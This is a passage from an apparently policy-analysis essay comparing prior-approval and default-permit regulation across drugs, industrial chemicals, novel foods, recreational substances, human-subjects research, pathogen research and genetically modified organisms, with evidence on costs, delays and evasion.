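The most serious objection is that drug research may have been getting harder anyway. Economists tried to account for this by using Britain as a control. In the late 1960s, American companies got about a sixth as many new drugs for each dollar of research as they had at the start of the decade, while British companies got about a third as many. If causes other than the law cut productivity to a third in both countries, the stricter American law would explain why American productivity fell by a further half. That would agree with Peltzman's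 estimate that the cost doubled.

However, Britain, the control in this comparison, also had some regulation. It set up a voluntary safety review after thalidomide, though it did not yet require proof of effectiveness. American companies could also move their trials abroad, so the comparison may overstate how much American regulation harmed invention worldwide.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that doctors could prescribe in Britain and the United States. He found that in the decade after 1962, about four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. Critics called this the "drug lag". Britain's speed also harmed some patients, because the heart drug practolol, which doctors there could prescribe from 1970, damaged their eyes. The FDA never approved practolol.

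This persuaded few officials. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy specialists gave to attempts to measure the costs of drug regulation. A later Cato Institute article puts the cost of a new drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, although prices in general had less than doubled. Regulation probably does not explain the whole increase, since the comparison with Britain attributes only a doubling to it.

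In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan studied two cases in which American rules became looser. Easier approval of generic drugs from 2017 brought in more manufacturers and lowered prices, which Mulligan estimates outweighed the weaker incentive to invent new drugs. Faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. Both cases are good evidence for quicker approval but weaker evidence for abolishing the approval requirement, because the first two vaccines still went through trials with more than 70,000 volunteers.

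The drug studies cannot show how much of the damage came from ending approval by silence, because Congress also demanded proof of effectiveness and regulated trials in the same law. A company that had to run large trials for several years would have introduced fewer drugs even if the FDA's silence had still counted as consent.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

American law on industrial chemicals comes closer to a test of the silence rule. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA did not act, the company could start. The company did not have to test the chemical first, and the EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could demand tests.

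An amendment that took effect on 22 June 2016 requires the EPA to make a positive finding on every new chemical. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that before 2016 the agency made a formal decision about risk for only about 20 per cent of new chemicals. It "dropped" the other 80 per cent from review and let them go to market. Many of these had gone through a quick screening, so the lack of a formal decision often meant that an official had found nothing alarming. Requiring a finding for every chemical increased the number of formal decisions about fivefold.

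| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Share of completed reviews that allowed the chemical without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 16% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 16% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 66% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 55% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 43% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 23% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 14% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 19% |

The number of notices halved between 2018 and 2019, when the amendment was more than two years old. At the start of the 2019 fiscal year, the EPA had raised the standard fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000. The timing suggests that the fee contributed more to the fall than the end of the silence rule did, although companies may also have taken two years to react to the slower reviews.

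The last column can vary widely under a single statute. Of the chemicals the EPA finished reviewing, it allowed two-thirds without restrictions in 2019 but only one in seven in 2023. For small-volume chemicals, which qualify for a shorter review, the agency denied no applications in 2019, but in 2022 it denied 119 and granted 156. The chemicals may have differed from year to year, but the government had also changed, and new officials had revised the policy on how to judge them. Who runs a global enforcer could matter as much as its default rule.

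Delay has been the main drawback. The *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports a backlog of 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, slightly below the 584 in January, and forecasts that reviews will continue to exceed 90 days. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby, counted 446 full notices under review in early 2026, of which 409 had waited longer than 90 days and 307 longer than a year. Applicants cause some of the delay. In April 2025 nearly a third of the open notices were awaiting information or a signed order from the company.

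The law lets the EPA extend its review of a new chemical to 180 days. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes that the agency often gets the applicant's permission to take longer. Applicants have good reason to agree, because they cannot sell the chemical until the EPA makes a finding.

The EPA has rarely banned a new chemical outright. Of the 2,267 reviews that ended between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA allowed the chemical without restrictions in 34 per cent and with restrictions in 44 per cent. Companies withdrew their submissions in another 21 per cent. The EPA blocked a chemical, either altogether or until the company supplied more information, in only 23 reviews, or 1 per cent.

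A court later cancelled nine of those 23 orders. They concerned a company whose process for treating plastic containers produced "forever chemicals", which hardly break down in nature. The EPA had classed the process as a significant new use, but the judges held that it was not new because the company had been using it since 1983. The agency could still have acted under its powers over existing chemicals, though more slowly.

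The 1976 law has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without review. A company can keep using one of these chemicals but has to wait for the EPA before replacing it with something safer.

Nobody has measured whether the 2016 amendment made people healthier. The EPA now restricts more chemicals, but the harm avoided would be spread thinly over many people and years. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken the law.

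### Foods that Europeans had not eaten

The European Union uses a simple cutoff date to define novel foods. A food is novel if people in the Union did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. Nobody may sell a novel food until the European Commission authorises it, normally after the European Food Safety Authority has assessed it.

The date makes the trigger easy to state, but it has little to do with danger. Chia seeds counted as novel even though people in Mexico and Guatemala have eaten them for centuries. In 2003 a company applied to sell them in bread, and it received permission in 2009. European law now has a faster route for foods with at least 25 years of safe use elsewhere. National authorities and the Food Safety Authority have four months to raise a safety objection. If they raise none, the Commission authorises the food. Europe kept its trigger but moved the silence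 rule for traditional foods much closer to default-permit.

American law has left far more to companies. Since 1958 it has exempted from prior approval ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* explains that a manufacturer may decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies, and need not tell the FDA.

Tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree, shows how this can fail. In 2022 an American company put it in a frozen lentil dish. Nearly 400 people reported illness after eating the dish, some with liver damage, and 133 went to hospital. The company recalled the dish within about two months of its launch, and in 2024 the FDA announced that tara flour did not meet the GRAS standard. In Europe the company would have needed authorisation first, unless it could show that Europeans already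 ate the flour before 1997. An assessment might not have found the problem, though, because scientists took a long time to work out what in the flour had made people ill.

The American rule is now moving towards more oversight. In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending companies' right to judge safety on their own. The rule the agency proposed in August 2026 is milder and would make companies report their conclusions, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes a shorter notice for ingredients already in use and exceptions for those the FDA has already accepted.

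The proposal would let companies keep selling an ingredient before and during the notification process, so it would not create prior approval (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues at the law firm Holland & Knight, *From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Its main effect would be to let the FDA know what people are eating. The public can comment until 9 December 2026. Manatt calculates in *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* that companies would have to comply about 20 months after a final rule. In *Self-GRAS No More*, Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious legal challenge. Congress is also considering reform bills, which Akin Gump discusses in *A New Recipe for GRAS*.

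Comparing the health of Europeans and Americans would reveal nothing about these rules, because Europe and the United States differ in so many other ways, from portion sizes to health care. Researchers also cannot compare how many bad ingredients each system let through, because American companies have never had to report what they added. Under a default-permit rule that does not require notice, regulators lack most of the evidence they would need to withdraw permission.

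### Changing a molecule to escape a list

Recreational drugs give the clearest evidence on evasion. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act of 1971 bans drugs by listing them, so when the government bans a compound, a chemist can alter its structure slightly and sell a legal product with a similar effect. Synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis and can be much stronger, went through this cycle, with Britain banning one group in 2009, a second in 2013 and a third in 2016.

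The cycle was too fast for most governments. Europe's monitoring agency recorded 101 substances for the first time in 2014. In New Zealand, adding a drug to the list could take up to two years after experts recommended it. At the European rate, about 200 more substances could have appeared in that time.

Legislators had tried broader lists that covered whole families of compounds, and chemists moved on to other families. Britain and New Zealand both decided to stop listing molecules one by one, but they replaced that approach with different rules.

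### Britain's general ban

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, bans the production and supply of any substance that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines, scientific research and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. Because the ban depends on a substance's effect, producers can no longer avoid the law by changing the molecule. The Act provides no way to apply for approval of a new recreational drug, so it is a prohibition with exceptions, which is stricter than a prior-approval rule.

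Laws that cover substances based on their effects lead to their own disputes. Sellers of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) argued in court that it was a medicine or that it was not psychoactive, and other defendants questioned the tests for synthetic cannabinoids. The courts rejected these arguments, but prosecutors still need laboratory evidence of how a substance acts on the nervous system, and that evidence takes time to produce if nobody has studied the substance.

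The Home Office evaluated the ban after two years. Its *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 shops had stopped selling the substances and another 31 had closed. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 17 had announced a move elsewhere in Europe, and only three of the rest were still active in August 2017. The share of people in England and Wales who had used such a substance in the past year fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent among those aged 16 to 59, and from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent among those aged 16 to 24.

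The fall was probably real. Overall drug use did not decline at the same time, and the fall was among people who admitted using other illegal drugs, so embarrassment is unlikely to explain it. But the ban took effect across the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland had already closed many shops, and the government added the third group of synthetic cannabinoids to the 1971 list only seven months after the ban began.

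The ban worked less well on people who did not buy from shops. Use in prisons continued and in some cases increased. Street dealers took over much of the trade. Deaths related to these substances rose in Scotland but fell in England and Wales. Use of nitrous oxide, which the ban also covered, hardly changed.

New substances also kept arriving. Government laboratories identified eight that were new to Britain in the year before the ban and eight in the year after, though their samples were few and not representative. However, a Welsh testing service found only 12 synthetic cannabinoids in the year after the ban, compared with 46 in the year before. The Home Office suggests that chemists still had reasons to innovate, because the 1971 list carries heavier penalties and because they design for a world market. Humphries (2022), in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, reviews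 the later evidence and finds a gap between politically convenient legislation and actual reductions in harm.

### New Zealand's unused approval scheme

New Zealand tried prior approval for recreational drugs in its Psychoactive Substances Act of July 2013, which allowed companies to sell a drug if they could first show that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) describes the position before the Act as "legal until proven to be unsafe". Between 200 and 300 products were on sale in a legal grey area at that time.

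The scheme started with interim approvals for some products already on the market. During this period, according to a minister's statement in Scoop's *Five Harmful Psychoactive Products off Shelves*, the market shrank to 41 products, and the number of outlets fell from an estimated 3,000–4,000 before the Act to fewer than 170. Some of the products differed little. In the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Interim product approvals*, Anarchy, Voodoo and Karma are all listed as coming from the same company and containing the same synthetic cannabinoid.

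Public concern about these products continued, and protesters objected to testing them on animals. In May 2014 New Zealand's Parliament revoked all the interim approvals. Its *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014* also added the principle that nobody may use animals in trials to assess whether a product should be approved. The expert committee may use animal evidence to ban a product but not to approve one. In the New Zealand Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation*, Stewart Jessamine, an official responsible for the scheme, explains that approval was impossible without animal testing.

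The official record suggests that no product has received full approval under the scheme. By December 2018 the New Zealand Ministry of Health had approved none, and its register recorded that nobody had applied. In 2026 the Ministry was still telling applicants that "the first product approval" would take at least two years from application. An application costs NZ$175,000, and the fee for an approved product would be a further NZ$88,000 a year, so few companies would apply when they cannot complete the process.

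With no legal products, the trade moved to the black market. Convictions under the Act rose from 7 in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and seizures of synthetic cannabinoids rose from 105 in 2014 to 501 in 2017, though the total weight seized had no clear trend. In 2018 the coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to psychoactive substances. These deaths are weak evidence against prior approval itself, because stronger compounds were spreading worldwide and the 2014 amendment had disabled the scheme. Researchers had also noted fewer medical emergencies from synthetic cannabinoids soon after the interim products left the shops.

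*Safer drug laws for Aotearoa New Zealand* (Kolodziej, Judge and colleagues, 2025), published by a charity that favours reform, calls the Act promising but soon "hamstrung to the point of uselessness". The government still uses the Act to ban products. Since June 2026, it has applied to nitrous oxide canisters of more than 10 grams that sellers market for whipping cream (New Zealand Customs Service, *NZ Customs Release*, 2026).

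A seller of a new recreational drug is in much the same position in New Zealand as in Britain, even though only New Zealand's law offers a route to approval. Similarly, an enforcer that required proof of the polymer's safety before anyone could make it would have banned the work without having to justify a ban.

### Refusals, silence and hidden work

New Zealand's regulator has formally refused no product, and the EPA has stopped only 1 per cent. Refusal rates this low can make a system look more generous than it is, because the losses that researchers have estimated, such as Peltzman's 25 drugs a year, are mostly products that nobody submitted. A global enforcer therefore could not measure its false refusals by counting rejected applications. It would need to estimate how many people would have applied under a different rule, and the dispute over Peltzman's figures shows how hard that is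 even with good records and another country for comparison.

Silence rules are less rigid in practice than in the statute. Kelsey delayed thalidomide for more than a year under a 60-day rule by finding the application incomplete, and the EPA overruns its deadlines with applicants' consent. A rule that lets work proceed if officials don't respond therefore constrains an alert official much less than an absent one. A rule that forbids work until officials respond protects against absent officials, but it also removes the pressure to decide, and the chemicals backlog suggests that applicants may then wait a long time. The enforcer could reduce both problems by treating silence as consent only for low-risk classes of work, as the European rules on modified microbes do.

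The drug laws also suggest that people evade bans in two ways. Some alter the molecule to stay legal, which a rule triggered by a substance's effects largely prevents. Others sell the same molecule in secret, and changing the default does nothing to stop them. Britain's ban reduced use mainly among people who had relied on open sales. That is a worthwhile gain for ordinary harms. But if one group could use a technology to destroy civilization, ending open sales would not stop the most dangerous people, and the enforcer would have to rely on policing.

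### Why these records cannot reveal a catastrophe

Product laws mostly apply when someone wants to sell something. TSCA exempts small quantities made for research, and Britain's ban exempts research altogether. The chemist could make a flask of the polymer under either law without approval, so neither law prevents an experiment that is itself dangerous.

These laws also rely on victims to reveal which products are dangerous. Sick people and their doctors did so for the 1937 syrup, thalidomide and tara flour, and governments then removed the products and in some cases changed the law. American officials learned what thalidomide did to babies because it had already been sold in other countries. Most of the evidence for and against these laws comes from harms that were terrible for the people affected but left everyone else able to respond.

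Finally, too few chemicals have been reviewed to show whether review prevents catastrophes. Suppose each new chemical had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending civilization, a risk the enforcer would consider appalling. The EPA completed reviews of 2,267 chemicals between 2016 and 2025, and the chance that even one of them would be ruinous is about 2 per cent. A useless reviewer would therefore have had about a 98 per cent chance of producing the same record of survival as a perfect one.

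## What prior review has done to scientific research

A scientist who applies to run an experiment has only a plan to submit, whereas a company that applies to sell a drug can send a sample. The scientist's application must describe results that nobody has yet, and if the scientist could predict them reliably, there would be little point in running the experiment. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, raised this objection to the American pathogen rules of 2026 in a *Science* report, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

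Research plans also change after reviewers approve them. An unexpected reading may lead a laboratory to work its reviewers never considered, and the permit then covers work the laboratory is no longer doing. Sometimes the danger appears only in the results, as it might with the chemist's polymer.

### Freedom of inquiry

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for leaving scientists free of central direction in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared them to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each person watches which pieces the others fit and decides what to try next. If one director had to decide every move, the group would work no faster than the director could think, because the director wouldn't know what each helper had just noticed.

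Polanyi also recalled appearing on a BBC programme with Bertrand Russell in January 1945. When asked what practical use the theory of relativity might have, neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. Polanyi used the story to argue against planning science for its usefulness, but it raises the same problem for anyone who hopes to predict harm.

His argument is about directing research, and an enforcer would only veto it. If the enforcer forbids a few lines of research, scientists are still free to pursue the rest. The damage depends mostly on how often they need approval. Suppose a scientist takes 20 steps a year, each depending on the last, and each approval takes 30 days. If every step needs approval, a year's work takes more than two and a half years. If one approval covers the whole project, it takes 13 months.

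In *The New Censorship* (2004), the legal scholar Philip Hamburger objects to requiring permission for research on people at all. He compares review by committees to the licensing of printers in seventeenth-century England. English law later rejected the need for permission to publish but accepted punishment for harmful publications. Licensing burdens the innocent along with the guilty, and the censor does not have to prove anything. The comparison fits interviews and surveys best, since they consist largely of talking and writing.

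The philosopher Hans Jonas had given the main reply in *Freedom of Scientific Inquiry and the Public Interest* (1976). He argued that the traditional defence of free thought assumes that thinking harms nobody, but modern science learns by doing things to the world. An experiment is therefore an action, and society can restrict it as it restricts other actions. For example, a person may think about explosives anywhere but may not test them beside a school. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper that the NIH commissioned from the philosopher Michael Selgelid, adds a concern about fairness, because people who catch a virus that escapes from a laboratory never agreed to the risk and may not share in the benefits.

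Jonas's reply seems right about experiments that endanger outsiders, but it only justifies letting an authority stop risky work. It does not justify default-deny, which would require scientists to ask permission even when their work shows no sign of risk. The reply is also weaker when the idea itself is dangerous, as in Bostrom's story in which nuclear weapons are easy to make.

### Committees for research on people

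Prior review has its longest history in research on human subjects. In 1972 Americans learned that government health officials had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to today's system, in which an institutional review board must approve most federally funded studies of people before they begin. The board is usually a committee at the researcher's own university or hospital. Federal rules set no deadline for its decision, and the study cannot start without one.

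Lee Green and three colleagues measured how review boards behave in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They sent 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics the same low-risk observational study, designed to qualify for a short form of review. Ten sites gave it the short review and 31 required full review. One exempted it from review, although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too dangerous.

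Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The research team spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12 per cent asked for any change to the study's substance or procedures. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted.

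Because the study was the same everywhere, these figures are a good measure of the burden of variation, but they don't measure how much protection the boards provide, since the study posed little risk to anyone. Boards have also missed serious dangers. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma experiment that a board at Johns Hopkins had approved. Neither the researchers nor the board had found reports from the 1950s linking the chemical to lung damage.

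The government has gradually restored a default-permit rule for some research. Since 1981 it has exempted many surveys, interviews and studies of existing records. A revision that took effect in 2019 added brief, harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults to the exemptions and ended yearly re-approval for most low-risk studies. But many universities still require researchers to ask an official whether their work is exempt, so even exempt studies there face a small permission step.

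A rule can also trigger review for the wrong activity. Hospitals in Michigan had cut bloodstream infections by up to two-thirds with a checklist for inserting catheters. In 2007 federal officials decided that the project was research and should have had fuller review, and data collection stopped until they changed their position early the next year. Any hospital could have used the checklist without permission, and needed approval only to measure systematically whether it worked.

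### Listed pathogens

After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress tightened controls on dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that held a listed organism had to register, and their staff had to pass background checks. The system is mainly default-permit with a list of controlled organisms, although it requires approval for a few kinds of experiment.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the new laws. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium not on the select agent list. For the listed organisms, the numbers of papers, authors and newcomers all rose after 2002, and more organisations worked together.

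But the government had also greatly increased funding for work on these organisms, and each paper now took two to five times as much grant money as before. Authors also joined and left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

The rules probably did not cause the whole increase in cost. Some of the money paid for buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and a sudden increase in grants would reach weaker projects under any rules. The study shows that a field can grow under tight controls if someone funds it. A global enforcer with no mandate to fund research could impose such controls but could not offset them with funding.

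### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on them to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use other money to create and study new lines. The rule worked like Europe's cutoff date for novel foods, except that it controlled funding and offered no way to get a new line approved.

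Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect from the papers that cited the field's key early discoveries. They compared American papers with foreign ones, and stem cell research with a comparable area of biology that the policy did not affect. They subtracted any American shortfall that also appeared in the other field and attributed the rest to the policy.

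American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was concentrated between 2001 and 2003 and then shrank. The recovery came from scientists at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators, so the policy did the most lasting damage to people without rich institutions or contacts abroad. The world lost less than the United States did because foreign laboratories could continue the work.

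Money from other sources also helped. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research. President Barack Obama lifted the federal limit in 2009, but it has partly returned. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes in research rules, records that in January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic cell lines while it assessed alternatives. Researchers may still use federal money to study lines the agency had already approved.

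### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The dispute over "gain-of-function" research on pathogens is the closest recent parallel to the enforcer's problem. In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to suspend such work for 60 days, but the suspension lasted a year.

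The American government then wrote a series of rules, each with a different scope:

| Rule | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 oversight policy | Federally funded work with any of 15 listed agents that was likely to have one of seven effects | All other agents |
| 2014 funding pause | New federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals through the air | Work urgently needed for public health or national security |
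| 2017 framework | Federally funded enhancement that creates a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen | Pathogens found in nature, however dangerous |
| 2026 policy | Federally funded work with any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | Purely computational work |

Under an unusual rule in a 2013 framework for bird flu, officials could fund the creation of a more transmissible virus only if it could also have evolved naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If nature would never produce the pathogen, studying it offers little protection, and a laboratory accident is almost the only way it could start an outbreak. Novelty is a reason for refusal in this case because it removes the benefit but leaves the danger. Epstein criticises the government's 2024 policy for dropping the principle.

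The 2014 pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, reported that the NIH's infectious-disease institute had sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The pause was therefore narrow, since the institute had made 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year alone. In a question-and-answer sheet, HHS, the health department, asked scientists to assess whether the pause applied to their own projects and warned that the number affected could change.

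The number of paused projects rose to 21, according to Discover. Some of the work was clearly protective. KBIA (2014) reported that the pause had affected efforts to develop a small laboratory animal that could catch MERS, a dangerous coronavirus that had recently emerged in the Middle East. Researchers need such animals to test treatments. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins told the *New York Times* that the agency had made exceptions for ten of the 21 projects, five on influenza and five on MERS.

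NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended a 38-month pause, though officials had hoped to finish their review in less than a year.

A project's regulatory status can change halfway through, as one grant shows. In May 2016 the NIH wrote to EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that studied bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. In the letter, published by Judicial Watch (2022), officials wrote that a progress report had led them to think the work might fall under the pause. After an exchange of letters, the NIH let the work continue on the condition that the scientists would stop and report it if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain.

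This was a sensible way to handle results that nobody could predict, but it relied on the researchers to report them. In 2021 the NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to report promptly that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth replied that it had disclosed the result in a routine report in 2018. The viruses in those experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

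Like nearly all these rules, the 2017 framework also had a gap for research without federal funding. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* describes a 2022 dispute over an experiment at Boston University, whose officials maintained that the rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding.

### The order of 2025 and the rules of 2026

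The broader executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had new rules, and ended funding for such work in "countries of concern" such as China (Reason, 2025). Experts who supported tighter control still found the wording vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Treatment Action Group reported that the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

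About half of the 40 projects still on hold in 2026 concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that antibiotics can treat. Huxiu also reports that the NIH stopped some antibody studies that used no pathogens. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus and affected at most 21 projects. The 2025 order covered a broad category of outcomes, and cautious officials stopped work that few scientists thought could start a pandemic.

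The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the U.S. government took 441 days to issue the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy replaces lists of pathogens with a list of outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. It bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of such an outcome and could seriously harm society. The ban extends to mirror organisms and to rebuilding extinct pathogens.

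Research is "potential" gain-of-function research if relevant experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" that it will have one of these outcomes, and an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. In the study by Greene and colleagues, experts disagreed widely about this kind of question. The board should answer within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency, but missing the deadline does not count as approval.

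Scientists bear the burden of proof. Applicants for federal life-science funding must first state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and the board may check up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If the work later proves to be in the banned category, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise an unexpected result of this kind can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years.

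That penalty could discourage a lot of harmless research. Suppose a borderline project is worth one year of a laboratory's output, and a safer topic is worth 80 per cent as much. If the penalty takes away five years of output, the scientist should choose the safer topic whenever the chance of being penalised exceeds 4 per cent. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

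The American Society for Microbiology warned in a statement that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but researchers cannot always tell early on which work will lead to one. In October 2026 the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wild animals. Scientists quoted in SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) thought the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

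Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. Harvard Medical School's list, which has entries up to 16 November, still showed the flagged projects as paused. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a separate biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards but cut paperwork for low-risk work.

### New Zealand's new organisms

All these American rules depend largely on federal money. New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996 went further. It forbids anyone, whoever pays, to import, develop, field-test or release a new organism without approval, and the work stays forbidden if the authority does not answer. An organism is new if it is genetically modified or if its species was not in the country just before 29 July 1998, when this part of the law took effect.

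New Zealand has good reason to treat new species as dangerous, based on much better evidence than novelty alone. Its native birds evolved with almost no land mammals, and the stoats, rats and possums that people brought in have killed enormous numbers of them. A new species can reproduce and spread, and people can rarely remove it after that.

In July 1997, just before the law took effect, officials acting under an older biosecurity law refused a request from farmers and local councils to import a virus that kills rabbits. By late August, farmers had smuggled the virus in anyway and were spreading it with a mixture made from the organs of infected rabbits. The government soon gave up and made its use legal.

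The approval system has worked reasonably well for some purposes and, unlike the country's scheme for recreational drugs, has approved many applications. The authority has approved insects to control weeds and, in 2011, 11 species of dung beetle. Committees at universities and research institutes can approve low-risk genetic work in the laboratory, so routine experiments do not need a national decision.

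Prior review has been harder to apply to open-ended research. AgResearch, a state-owned farming institute, applied in 2008 to develop genetically modified animals of several species, without specifying every change it might make. In 2009 the High Court ruled that the applications were too general for anyone to assess the risks. The next year the authority approved a narrower application for cattle, sheep and goats. The judge's objection was reasonable, but a scientist exploring which modifications might work cannot list them all in advance.

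Releasing modified plants has been harder still. New Zealand farmers had not grown any genetically modified crop commercially by the end of 2025, and AgResearch took field trials of a modified ryegrass to the United States. The law probably contributed a good deal to this, but many exporters also feared losing customers who wanted unmodified food, and the main modified crops elsewhere, such as soybeans and cotton, matter little in New Zealand.

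The novelty trigger has also become outdated. In 2013 the authority decided that trees altered with certain gene-editing tools did not count as genetically modified. The High Court overruled it in 2014, and the government then confirmed in regulations that organisms produced by older methods, which use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, remained exempt. A breeder therefore needs approval to make one known change with a newer tool, but not to make thousands of unknown changes with the older methods.

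A bill introduced in December 2024 would replace most of this with rules based on risk. Gene edits that conventional breeding could also produce would need no approval, and a regulator would license riskier work. A parliamentary committee reported on it in October 2025, but the bill had not become law by the end of that year, partly because one of the governing parties had reservations.

### How scientists adapt

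Scientists can respond to a restriction by waiting, giving up, moving the work abroad or changing the topic. These responses do very different amounts of damage, but they look much the same in a count of missing papers.

Suppose a country requires approval for 100 projects, each worth 1 unit. Of these, 60 go ahead after a delay that reduces their value by 5 per cent, 10 stop for good, 10 move abroad, and scientists drop the other 20 for projects worth half as much.

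| Response | Projects | Loss to the country | Loss to the world | Papers missing from the country's output in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Abandonment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Movement abroad | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Change of topic | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 33 | 23 | 40 |

A study that counted the country's papers would find 40 per cent of them missing, even though the world had lost only 23 per cent of the value. The estimate for stem cells could be misread in the same way. If a global enforcer applied the same rule everywhere, nobody could move the work abroad, and the world's loss could rise to 33 per cent.

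The responses also differ in how much danger they remove. A virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory can still reach everyone, so moving the work abroad may not reduce the danger, and may increase it if the new laboratory is less careful. Delay helps only if reviewers or scientists use the time to make the work safer. Abandoning a project or changing topic does remove the danger, but scientists give up harmless projects this way too.

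There is little evidence on how often scientists choose each response. The best-known stem-cell researcher to leave the United States was Roger Pedersen, who moved from California to Cambridge in 2001, but a few famous cases don't show how often scientists leave. Shea listed possible effects of the 2014 pause, including that research would be delayed and that scientists would leave the field or move abroad, but did not measure any of them.

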